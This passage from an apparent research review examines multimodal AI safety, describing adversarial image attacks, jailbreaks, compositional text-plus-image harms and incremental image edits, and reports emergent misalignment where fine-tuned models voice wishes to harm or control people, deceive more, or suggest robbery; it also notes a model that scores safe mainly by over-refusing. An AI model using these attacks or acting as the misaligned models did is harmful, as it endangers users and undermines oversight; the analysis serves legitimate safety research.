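Much stronger evidence comes from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026). It reports tests on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of source and target images for each system. The new attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. On one version of GPT-5.6, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%.

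These findings needn't contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because the attackers had different goals. Separately trained encoders all have to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so they may share the features that an attack on object identity exploits. To get a harmful answer, an attacker must also make the language model respond in a particular way, which may depend on details that differ between models. The attack methods also differed, so the goals may not be the only reason for the different results.

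None of these studies used a substitute model to create an altered image and then tested that image on several tasks in the same closed system, so they don't show how many of a product's features a single image could mislead.

### The missing specialist

Results from Zhao et al. and Lin et al. show that one altered image can mislead a unified model on several tasks, often about the same object. Neither group compared a unified model with specialists trained on the same data, so their results do not establish that doing several tasks makes a model easier to attack.

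The nearest evidence comes from attacks that transfer between separately trained models for different tasks. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks built on models that match images with text worked notably less well on separate models for captioning and for finding a described object. It attributes this to differences in the models' data, architecture and training goals. This result fits the view that separate models limit the spread of an attack, as does the Zhang group's finding on NYUv2 that sharing parameters increased that spread.

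But *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports strong transfer in a very similar test, also from image–text matching to captioning and object finding. The results may differ because the attacks in *Hierarchical Refinement* applied the same change to every image, which is harder than tailoring the change to each one.

To test whether shared weights cause the joint failure, researchers could train one unified model and four specialists with the same architecture and photographs, then build the strongest possible single image against all four tasks, once for the unified model and once for the specialists. Comparing the unified model's 47.1% with the 23.8% expected under independence can't settle this, because specialists could have different single-task rates and could also fail together. If one image could fool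 all four specialists about as often as one could fool the unified model on all four tasks, shared weights would explain little of the joint failure.

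## Whether safety training holds across text, images, audio and generation

An attacker may be able to get a harmful answer from a unified model just by asking, without altering an image. Developers guard against this with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) point out in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* that it is unclear whether guardrails built for text extend to images, although people often assume that a multimodal model inherits them.

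### Why refusals learned from text may fail elsewhere

Safety training on text makes a model more likely to refuse when a written request produces certain internal features. Shared weights make it possible for refusals to carry over when a user photographs the same request or speaks it aloud, but don't guarantee it. If the image encoder or speech codec produces features unlike those of the typed request, the model may interpret the request correctly and still not refuse, because training never linked those features to a refusal.

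Some requests contain no harmful text. A user might ask whether to drink something and attach a photograph of bleach. Neither the question nor the photograph is alarming alone, so a filter that checks them separately will pass both.

A model that generates images can also do harm in more ways, since it can produce a violent or deceptive picture as well as describe one. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) add in *UniSAFE* that a user can turn a harmless picture into a harmful one through a series of edits that each look innocent.

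Images and sound also give an attacker finer control than text does. In text, the attacker has to replace whole tokens. The gradient shows which direction would make a refusal less likely, but the nearest existing token may barely help or may change what the request means. In an image, the attacker can shift every pixel value slightly, and the tiny effects add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues calculated. One second of speech recorded at 16 kHz, a common rate, has 16,000 values the attacker can shift in the same way.

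Each value in a digital image usually has 256 levels, and the steps between them are small enough for an attacker to follow the gradient closely. Attackers lose some of this control with models such as Chameleon and Emu3, which turn images into discrete tokens. A small change then matters only if it changes the token assigned to part of the image, and this rounding has no useful gradient, although an attacker can approximate one. Fine control also helps most when the attacker has the model's weights, since the images that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised rarely worked on other models.

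### Requests that need both the words and the picture

*A Multimodal Safety Test Suite for Vision-Language Models* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) introduces MSTS, a set of 400 prompts that are dangerous only when the text and image are combined. The suite covers 40 hazard categories, with five photographs in each. Every photograph appears in two prompts, one asking for advice and one stating what the user intends to do. The researchers kept the wording plain because they had in mind vulnerable or malicious users without technical skill. They tested ten vision-language models in August 2024 and labelled all 4,000 responses by hand.

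They also recorded why a response was safe. It was "safe by design" if the model responded to the danger, for instance by discouraging the user. It was "safe by accident" if the model missed the danger and only described the photograph, asked for clarification or answered a question the user had not asked. The table gives both rates, in per cent, for seven of the models. The last column gives the unsafe share of responses after excluding those that were safe by accident.

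| Model | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Unsafe, without accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGen-MM | 14.0 | 54.0 | 30 |
| Qwen-2-VL | 7.3 | 53.0 | 16 |
| MiniCPM-2.6 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 8 |
| Idefics-3 | 4.5 | 42.0 | 8 |
| Cambrian | 2.5 | 13.8 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Idefics-3 looks safer than MiniCPM-2.6, but the two are level if we exclude responses that were safe only because the model misunderstood the prompt. Qwen-2-VL and MiniCPM-2.6 have the same unsafe rate overall, but Qwen-2-VL's is twice as high among the prompts it understood. This adjustment assumes that a model would treat the prompts it misunderstood like the ones it understood. Röttger and colleagues similarly infer that more capable versions of the same open models would plausibly give more unsafe responses.

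To isolate the effect of the image, the researchers rewrote every prompt as text alone and tested two models on these versions. MiniCPM-2.6's unsafe rate fell from 7.3% to 2.5%, and its accidents fell from 9.0% to 2.3%. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 1.0% in both formats, but its accidents fell from 5.5% to 0.5%, so it too understood the written prompts better.

Translating prompts can also make a model less safe. *MSTS* reports that MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe responses to 3.0% of the advice prompts in English and 36.5% in Hindi. In Arabic the rate was also 3.0%, but 82.0% of responses were safe only by accident. GPT-4o gave no unsafe responses to these prompts in any of the eleven languages. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) extends the approach with Japanese images and scores image recognition separately from safety.

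### Unified models and specialists

MSTS covers models that answer in text. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* whether a model becomes less safe when it learns to generate images as well as understand them. Their benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, contains 2,939 malicious requests in six safety categories and seven task types. Four types are questions about images, in which the harm lies in the image, in the question, in both or only in their combination. In the other three, the model is asked to write text, generate an image or edit one.

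A judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B, classifies whether each response is harmful given what the user wanted and whether it is harmful on its own. A response counts as safe only if it passes both checks. The judge agreed with human experts about 94% of the time on each check. A much larger judge model rated 31.2% of responses harmful in context, compared with 23.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the absolute rates are less certain than the 94% agreement suggests.

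Peng and colleagues tested 16 models: two text-only models, three vision-language models and 11 unified ones. Qwen2.5-VL, which takes in images but answers only in text, gave safe responses to 93% of requests. Eight of the nine open unified models scored between 39% and 69%. The ninth, Chameleon, scored 99%, largely by refusing. It refused at least 93% of the requests in every image-question category and had the lowest score of any model on a standard test of harmless visual questions. Two commercial unified models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, refused less than Chameleon and still scored 95% and 87%.

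The first version of *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* concluded that unification undermines the safety of the underlying language model. The later version says more cautiously that current unification methods don't reliably preserve that safety.

Peng and colleagues suggest that refusal and generation conflict, because a refusal requires the model to be nearly certain of its next token, whereas generation benefits from variety. They measured how much probability three models gave to refusal-like first tokens after 630 harmful text requests. The language model Qwen2.5-7B gave them 94.2%. Tar-7B and Bagel, two unified models built from it, gave them 17.3% and about 0.002%. The test involved no images, so poor image understanding can't explain the drop.

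### Whether unification is the cause

A simpler explanation is that the developers of open unified models did less safety training. Testing this requires comparing models of similar size that started from the same language model. The next table gives the percentage of safe responses for seven models with about 7 billion parameters each, grouped by the language model they started from, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. The last column averages only the five tasks that produce text, weighted by the number of requests, because an average over all tasks would penalise models for attempting image generation and editing.

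| Model | Started from | Generates images | Marked as safety-trained | Harmful text requests | Five text-output tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | No | Yes | 98.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | No | Yes | 98.7 | 93 |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | No | 89.4 | 69 |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | No | 66.0 | 68 |
| Bagel | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | No | 51.4 | 52 |
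| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | No | Yes | 97.8 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-VL-Base | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | No | No | 64.8 | 62 |
| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | Yes | No | 63.5 | 56 |

Peng and colleagues find a gap of 34 points on harmful text requests between Janus-Pro and DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which had safety training. The gap between Janus-Pro and DeepSeek-VL-Base, which is not marked as having had safety training, is 1.3 points on text requests and about 6 points across the five tasks. The two DeepSeek-VL models differ from each other by 23 points, although neither generates images. Even the 6-point gap may overstate how much unification reduces safety. DeepSeek-VL-Base scored only 49% on harmless visual questions, compared with 67% for Janus-Pro, so more of its safe responses may be accidental.

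The Qwen models give Peng and colleagues better support. Show-o2, Tar-7B and Bagel all started from a model that refused reliably, and all became less safe on written requests. However, the losses ranged from 9 to 47 points, so how developers unify a model evidently matters a lot. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smaller Tar-1.5B was safer on written requests than Tar-7B (87.6% against 66.0%).

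The loss might also be unrelated to image generation, since further training on other material can weaken refusals by itself. The first-token measurements can't separate these explanations, because any training that weakened refusals would produce the same result. A useful control would be Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same amount of further training on images, but without being taught to generate them. Qwen2.5-VL can't serve as that control because it is marked as safety-trained.

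In these results, how tightly a model couples its tasks doesn't predict its safety. Chameleon and Emu3 are both tightly coupled, but Chameleon had the highest overall safety rate of the 16 models and Emu3 the lowest (38.75%).

The same confusion affects another of the paper's findings, that most unified models handle harmful text more safely than harmful images. JanusFlow responded safely to 50.5% of requests in which both the question and the image were harmful, but to only 19.3% of those in which only the image was harmful. Six of the nine open unified models followed this pattern, but so did DeepSeek-VL-Base, which is not unified. The two safety-trained specialists and both commercial unified models did slightly better when only the image was harmful. Weakness against harmful images therefore seems more closely linked to a lack of safety training than to unification. However, the two tasks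 used different requests, and one set may have been harder.

### Harm in generated images

UniSAFE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, concentrates on image output. It has 6,802 test cases in seven task types, four that produce an image and three that produce text. The researchers first describe a harmful result, then write a different way to reach it for each task. For example, a model might be asked for the same harmful picture through a direct request, an edit, a combination of two pictures or a chain of four instructions. They wrote the cases so that each part seems harmless by itself.

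The researchers tested 15 models and used three judge models, whose average risk ratings correlated closely with those of human annotators (0.96). The table gives the percentage of cases that produced harmful output for nine of the 15 models. A dash means they did not test the model on that task.

| Model | Text to image | Image editing | Combining images | Multi-turn editing | Text to text | Image to text | Multimodal understanding |
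|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | – | 53.9 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | – | – | – | 48.7 | 47.3 | 43.6 |
| Bagel | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | – | – | – | 50.3 | 22.6 | 36.3 |
| Show-o | 60.6 | – | – | – | 15.5 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
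| Show-o2 | 65.8 | – | – | – | 54.1 | 13.2 | 39.9 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that image output is consistently riskier than text output. Averaged over tasks, this holds for 9 of the 12 models that produce both, but not for OmniGen2, Nexus-GEN or UniWorld-V1. The image tasks share 781 harmful targets and the text tasks share a different 1,226, so some of the difference could come from the researchers' choice of targets rather than the kind of output.

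GPT-5 averaged 30% harmful output on image tasks and 8% on text tasks. The model itself wrote most of the refusals on text tasks, but every refusal on image tasks came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request or returned nothing. Gemini 2.5's image refusals also came only from the system. Image safety in both products therefore appears to depend more on a separate filter than on learned refusals.

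GPT-5 was least safe when combining pictures, and Gemini was least safe in multi-turn editing. Many open models did less harm on these two tasks than when asked directly for a picture, probably because they can't do the tasks well. The benchmark's risk ratings support this explanation. A refusal scores 0, a harmless output scores 1, and harmful outputs score 2 or 3. On image-to-text tasks, Show-o produced no harmful output and had an average rating of 1.00, which means it almost never refused and was safe only by accident.

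Show-o2 produced more harmful output than its predecessor, Show-o, on all four tasks that both models perform. Lee and colleagues suspect that the change of language model from Phi-1.5 to Qwen2.5 is the cause, but Show-o2 may also interpret requests better. They report correlations between capability and harmfulness of 0.96 for text output and 0.53 for image output. But the four models they list for this comparison give correlations of 0.90 and −0.28, so the evidence that better image generators are less safe is weak.

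UniSAFE and Uni-SafeBench differ on whether unification makes models less safe. In UniSAFE, Qwen2.5-VL, which can't generate images, produced harmful output for 48.7% of written requests, hardly better than Janus-Pro (50.3%), Show-o2 (54.1%) or Bagel (54.5%). Qwen-Image, tested only on image output, had the worst text-to-image score of all. In Uni-SafeBench, however, Qwen2.5-VL was 47 points safer than Bagel on written requests. UniSAFE places harmful elements in ordinary contexts to avoid crude filters, while part of Uni-SafeBench comes from older collections of malicious requests. Qwen2.5-VL's safety training may therefore work mainly on openly harmful requests. If so, the protection that the unified models lost was fairly shallow.

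A unified model could in principle use its ability to understand images to check what it generates. Lee and colleagues asked the models whether their own outputs were unsafe and compared the answers with the judges' verdicts. Most leading models agreed with the judges about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5 produced the least harmful output but scored low on this test, so its safety doesn't seem to come from recognising harm in its finished outputs.

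### Whether text or images are riskier

UniSAFE, Uni-SafeBench and MSTS don't test speech, so they can't show whether a model that refuses a typed request would also refuse it when spoken. Direct comparisons exist for images, but their results conflict.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven models that were at the frontier in January 2026. Five of them answer in text, and the table gives the percentage of their responses that were safe, both for direct requests and for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals).

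| Model | Direct, text | Direct, image and text | Jailbreak, text | Jailbreak, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 54.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 82.5 | 41.2 | 75.4 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 72.0 | 31.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 83.3 | 33.4 | 78.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 68.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 |

On direct requests, adding images made two models less safe and three slightly safer. Qwen3-VL's gain comes from its low score on a text test of social bias that has no counterpart among the image tests. Without that test, its text average rises from 80.2% to 89.0%, above its score with images.

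Under jailbreaks, all five models look much safer with images than with text, but the text and image attacks were different. The text tests used 30 methods, some of which adapted to the model's replies over several turns. For every model, at least 94% of the harmful requests succeeded with one or more of these methods. The image tests used examples from public collections. Ma and colleagues did not optimise images against the models, because doing so is slow and unstable, so they did not test attacks that exploit the fine control an attacker has over an image. They nevertheless expect GPT-5.2 to withstand attacks that repeatedly query the model. That is a generous interpretation of a 97% score on public examples, especially since GPT-5.2 did better on them than on direct requests.

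The models also scored between 87% and 98% on a set of harmless-looking texts and images that become dangerous together. This suggests progress since the models in MSTS, but the scoring may be lenient. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, a text moderation model that can't see the picture, so it could pass an answer that is dangerous only because of what the picture shows. Uni-SafeBench also gives reason for caution, because Qwen2.5-VL was rated safe on 92% of its combined-harm questions but refused less than 1% of them. Some of the other safe answers may have warned the user, and some may have missed the danger.

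The remaining two models in the January evaluation generate images. Nano Banana Pro was safe on 60% of direct requests and 54% of jailbreaks, and often turned an unsafe request into a milder picture. Seedream 4.5 relied more on blocking requests, and was safe on 48% of direct requests and 20% of jailbreaks.

Ford and colleagues at the data company Appen ran a more closely matched test. In mid-2025, 26 red teamers (people who try to make a system misbehave) wrote 363 prompts with images and a text-only equivalent of each that used the same strategy. Seventeen annotators rated the responses without knowing which model or format had produced them. The table gives the percentage of ratings that found at least mild harm.

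| Model | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61 | 64 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45 | 32 |
| All four | 31 | 35 |

Text was slightly riskier than images overall, contrary to the researchers' expectations, but this result depends on GPT-4o. For the other three models combined, images were slightly riskier (38% against 37%).

In MSTS, GPT-4o was equally safe with text-only prompts and prompts that combined text and images, but in the Appen study it was nearly four times as likely to respond harmfully to text alone. The difference might come from the prompts. MSTS used plain questions, which GPT-4o almost always handled safely in either format. The Appen red teamers used tricks such as role-play, which may work less well when part of the prompt is in an image, either because the model reads images less well or because its developer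 screens them more strictly. With the same Appen prompts, Qwen VL Plus was more likely to respond harmfully when images were included, so the riskier format depends on the model as well as the attacker.

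## Whether training on one task damages behaviour on others

Training changes a network's weights, so the damage lasts, whereas an altered image does harm only when someone feeds it in. Researchers usually want knowledge from one domain to help in another, but Reed and colleagues, in their account of Gato, raised the risk that behaviour such as fighting in an arcade game could also carry over to the wrong context. That would matter in a network that also moves a real robot arm. A specialist trained only to stack blocks doesn't carry this risk because it never learned to fight.

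A generalist can also do the wrong task without any new training. Gato predicts each action partly from its own earlier actions, so a few actions that suit a similar task can lead it to continue with that task. The demonstration in its prompt reduces this risk.

### Gato's transfer experiments

How easily behaviour spreads should depend on how much the tasks share inside the network. Reed and colleagues tested the related question of whether training on many tasks helps a network learn a new one. They kept four tasks out of training: swinging up a pole on a cart, a simulated robot assembly task, collecting apples in a 3D environment, and Atari boxing. They fine-tuned smaller versions of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. One version had trained on all the other data, one only on data from the new task's domain, and one only on images and text, while the fourth had no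 prior training.

For the pole and assembly tasks, earlier training on all the data worked best, followed by training on the same domain. Training on images and text alone didn't help with the pole, and on assembly it gave worse results than no earlier training. For apple collecting, the network first trained on the same domain came close to the maximum score, so the other domains could add little. Images and text did help there, perhaps because the simulated scenes look fairly natural. For boxing, the network with no earlier training seemed to do better than the other three.

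Critics read these results as evidence that Gato mostly stores many separate skills in one set of weights. That seems about right for distant domains but too strong for related ones. In all of Gato's original stacking data, a robot put a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 real demonstrations and some simulated ones, Gato stacked blue on green in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

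If distant tasks share little, damage to one should leave the others mostly intact. The experiments measured how earlier training affected a new task, not how the new training affected the earlier tasks, so they don't test this directly. The boxing result also suggests that tasks can interfere with each other even when they have nothing useful to share.

### How new training overwrites old skills

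A network with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show how this interference works. For an input (x₁, x₂), it answers u·x₁ + v·x₂. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 1. Task B has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 0. With squared errors, the two losses are

L_A = (u − 1)² and L_B = (u + v)².

Training on task A alone, with both weights starting at zero, gives u = 1 and v = 0. The network then gets A exactly right, but its loss on B is 1. Suppose we next train it only on B. Both weights contribute equally to the error on B, so training lowers them by equal amounts until u = 0.5 and v = −0.5. The network now gets B exactly right, but its answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. This is catastrophic forgetting, the effect that Zhe and colleagues used to attack hidden tasks. Training on both tasks together would have avoided it by finding u = 1 and v = −1, which solves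 both.

Halfway through the training on B, at u = 0.75 and v = −0.25, the gradient of A's loss is (−0.5, 0) and the gradient of B's loss is (1, 1). Their dot product is −0.5. A negative product means that the gradients conflict, so a small gradient step that lowers one task's loss raises the other's. Training on both tasks together can still succeed, though the steps partly cancel. The conflict becomes permanent if the network has too few weights to solve both tasks. With u alone, A needs u = 1 and B needs u = 0, so even the best compromise gets both wrong.

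The damage depends on how similar the inputs are. A training step on B changes the answer to A in proportion to the dot product of their inputs, which is 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. If B's input were (0, 1), the dot product would be 0 and training on B would not affect A. In a large network, internal features take the place of these inputs and change during training, so the rule is only approximate. It predicts that training on one task will damage tasks with similar features and have little effect on others. A network trained on one task avoids the problem unless someone retrains it for a second.

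### Emergent misalignment

Training a large language model on a narrow task can introduce harmful behaviour elsewhere, as well as weaken old skills. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, and again in *Nature* in January 2026, that training chat models to write insecure code also made them give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the models open questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world, some answers expressed a wish to harm or control people.

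*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the controls. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so neither coding practice nor mere exposure to insecure code can explain the change. The effect seems to depend on the model giving bad code to a user who hasn't asked for it. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. A specialist that only completes code could learn the same bad habit, but it has no conversational behaviour that the habit could damage.

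The most thorough replication is Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They point out that the original study's headline rate of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions selected in advance, the rate was 6%. In their replication with GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

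They also ran several wider tests. The table gives GPT-4o's scores in per cent, where higher is better.

| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Ethical choices in text games (Machiavelli) | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Completing neutral sentences harmlessly | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
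| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

The damage was broad but uneven. Scores for deception almost halved, while the model refused harmful requests nearly as often as before, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the problem. On the question "What is your wish?", the average alignment score was 32 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, but on a message from a bored user the gap was under 3 points. Schreiber and Goldstein measure a 19.5-point loss of truthfulness relative to the model trained on secure code. This overstates the damage, because training on secure code had improved that score. The loss relative to the original model is 12 points.

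### Which models show it

Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on the same kinds of code, with up to two runs each. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences and scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version. A "base" model has not had the training that turns it into a chat assistant.

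| Model | Parameters (billions) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | run 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | run 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | run 2 |

None of the other seven models, which had between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned. Larger models tended to show more damage, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and damage across 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects could account for the correlation.

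A threshold of around 200 billion parameters for misalignment can't be a general rule, and the training data evidently matter at least as much as model size. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice instead of code became misaligned, although larger models were again affected more. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Turner and colleagues in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

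Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

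The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, so it had no malicious text to copy. Imitation of such text therefore can't be the whole explanation.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results in four models, each trained on three datasets. Between 16.67% and 35.00% of responses were misaligned, whereas training on aligned versions of the data rarely produced any misaligned responses.

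### Competing explanations

Fine-tuning may make a model forget its safety training, in which case some of its misaligned behaviour might be left over from pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared each misaligned model's scores with those of the corresponding pretrained model, question by question. The average correlation on their two larger question sets was only 0.30, so pretraining explains little of the variation.

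Two other findings make forgetting unlikely to be the main cause. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the ordinary version still refused harmful requests, which is the most obvious behaviour that safety training teaches.

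Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns to play a different character. Pretraining text comes from all kinds of people, including malicious ones. When the model is then trained to give bad advice, making a malicious character more active is an easy way to lower the training loss. That character also has other traits, so the model's behaviour changes on questions unrelated to the training data.

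To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity on test questions had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then raised or lowered the activity of each one. The most influential feature normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better. This is causal evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment, though it doesn't show that the model has adopted a complete character.

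The four-model study offers some support. In every model, training on misaligned data amplified features related to role-play, sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass restrictions. Only 7% to 27% of features changed.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data, as the two-weight example would predict, and they reject the idea of a general switch in character. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal features. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Answers to prompts closer to the training data were rated more evil, with an average rank correlation between distance and rating of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.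 When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, distance had no such effect.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues grouped prompts into bins of up to 20 and plotted each bin's average, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the result from the best-performing network layer. Their automated ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (0.60). Using a different method, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted scores from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. This share is still substantial, and it supports the view that the damage follows existing similarities between prompts.

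Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data without changing the content. Bad medical advice written as computer code produced much less misalignment than the same advice in a conversation. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This may be because conversational data is more similar to the conversational test questions.

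Experiments on Olmo, an open model, directly challenge an earlier claim that misaligned models share a single internal direction, which researchers could remove to repair any of them. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

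The two explanations are partly compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen features associated with malicious characters, but mainly on prompts similar to the training data. Wang and colleagues themselves found that models trained on insecure code misbehaved differently from those trained on bad advice, talking more about control and giving less harmful advice. However, the evidence from Li and colleagues rules out a strong version of the character account, in which training would affect all tasks equally and in the same way.

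### Limiting the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models at intervals during training on insecure code. They could stop training DeepSeek-V3.1 after 8 of 40 steps, when it had learned at least 93% of the task but was not yet significantly misaligned. Misalignment appeared in seven runs. At the last point where the test found no significant misalignment, the models in these runs had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of them. Some damage may have gone unnoticed by then, because the lack of a significant difference does not rule it out.

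Early stopping worked much less well for reckless medical advice, which is closer to the questions about safety and harm. Misalignment appeared after 38.6% of training on average, and no model could learn 90% of the task without it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found that misalignment generally increased as a model fitted bad data more closely. They tried several learning schedules on risky financial advice, and none gave clearly better behaviour for the same training loss. Stopping early therefore helps when the task is different enough from the misaligned behaviour for the model to learn the task first.

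The proportion of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 75% of the code examples were insecure, but with health advice, it was enough for 25% of the examples to be bad. The feature linked to malicious characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, though the model's answers still appeared normal. Developers might be able to use such features as an early warning.

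Wang and colleagues also reversed most of the damage easily. Retraining GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good data was therefore more effective at reducing the broader misalignment than at correcting the insecure coding.

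### Damage across images and text

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested whether the damage crosses modalities. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, an open vision-language model, on photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They then tested it on 250 questions about unrelated everyday photographs and 150 questions without images. A judge model scored three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100, and they used the worst of the three.

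Gulati and Raval used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The "rank" sets the size of the additions.

| LoRA rank | Questions with images | Questions without images |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |

The original model scored 1.37 on the questions with images. With small additions, the damage affected unrelated photographs but almost no text. With larger ones, it also affected text. Gulati and Raval conclude that testing a model on text alone can badly underestimate the damage. This is a fair warning for models trained on bad image data, but it doesn't show that images are inherently more vulnerable. All the training examples contained images, so the image questions resembled them more closely. The two sets also contained different questions. Training a model on harmful text and then testing it on matched questions with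 and without images would separate these explanations.

Gulati and Raval also report that a training set with only 10% harmful examples raised the image score to 39.12. The score and its margin of error are identical to those for rank 8, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

Repair worked less well than in GPT-4o. About 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated domain reduced the image score from 70.71 to 40.79, and adjusting the model's internal activity reduced it to 50.36 at best. The difference from GPT-4o could come from the model, the data or the harsher worst-of-three scoring. A specialist that only described faces might have learned the same racist answers, but they couldn't have spread to conversations about other subjects.

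### When the new data are harmless

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, though usually less. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in ordinary (dense) language models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments, the effect depended on the test. Training GPT-4o on secure code left its refusal rate at 99.0% but lowered its score for ethical choices in games from 84.6% to 80.8%.

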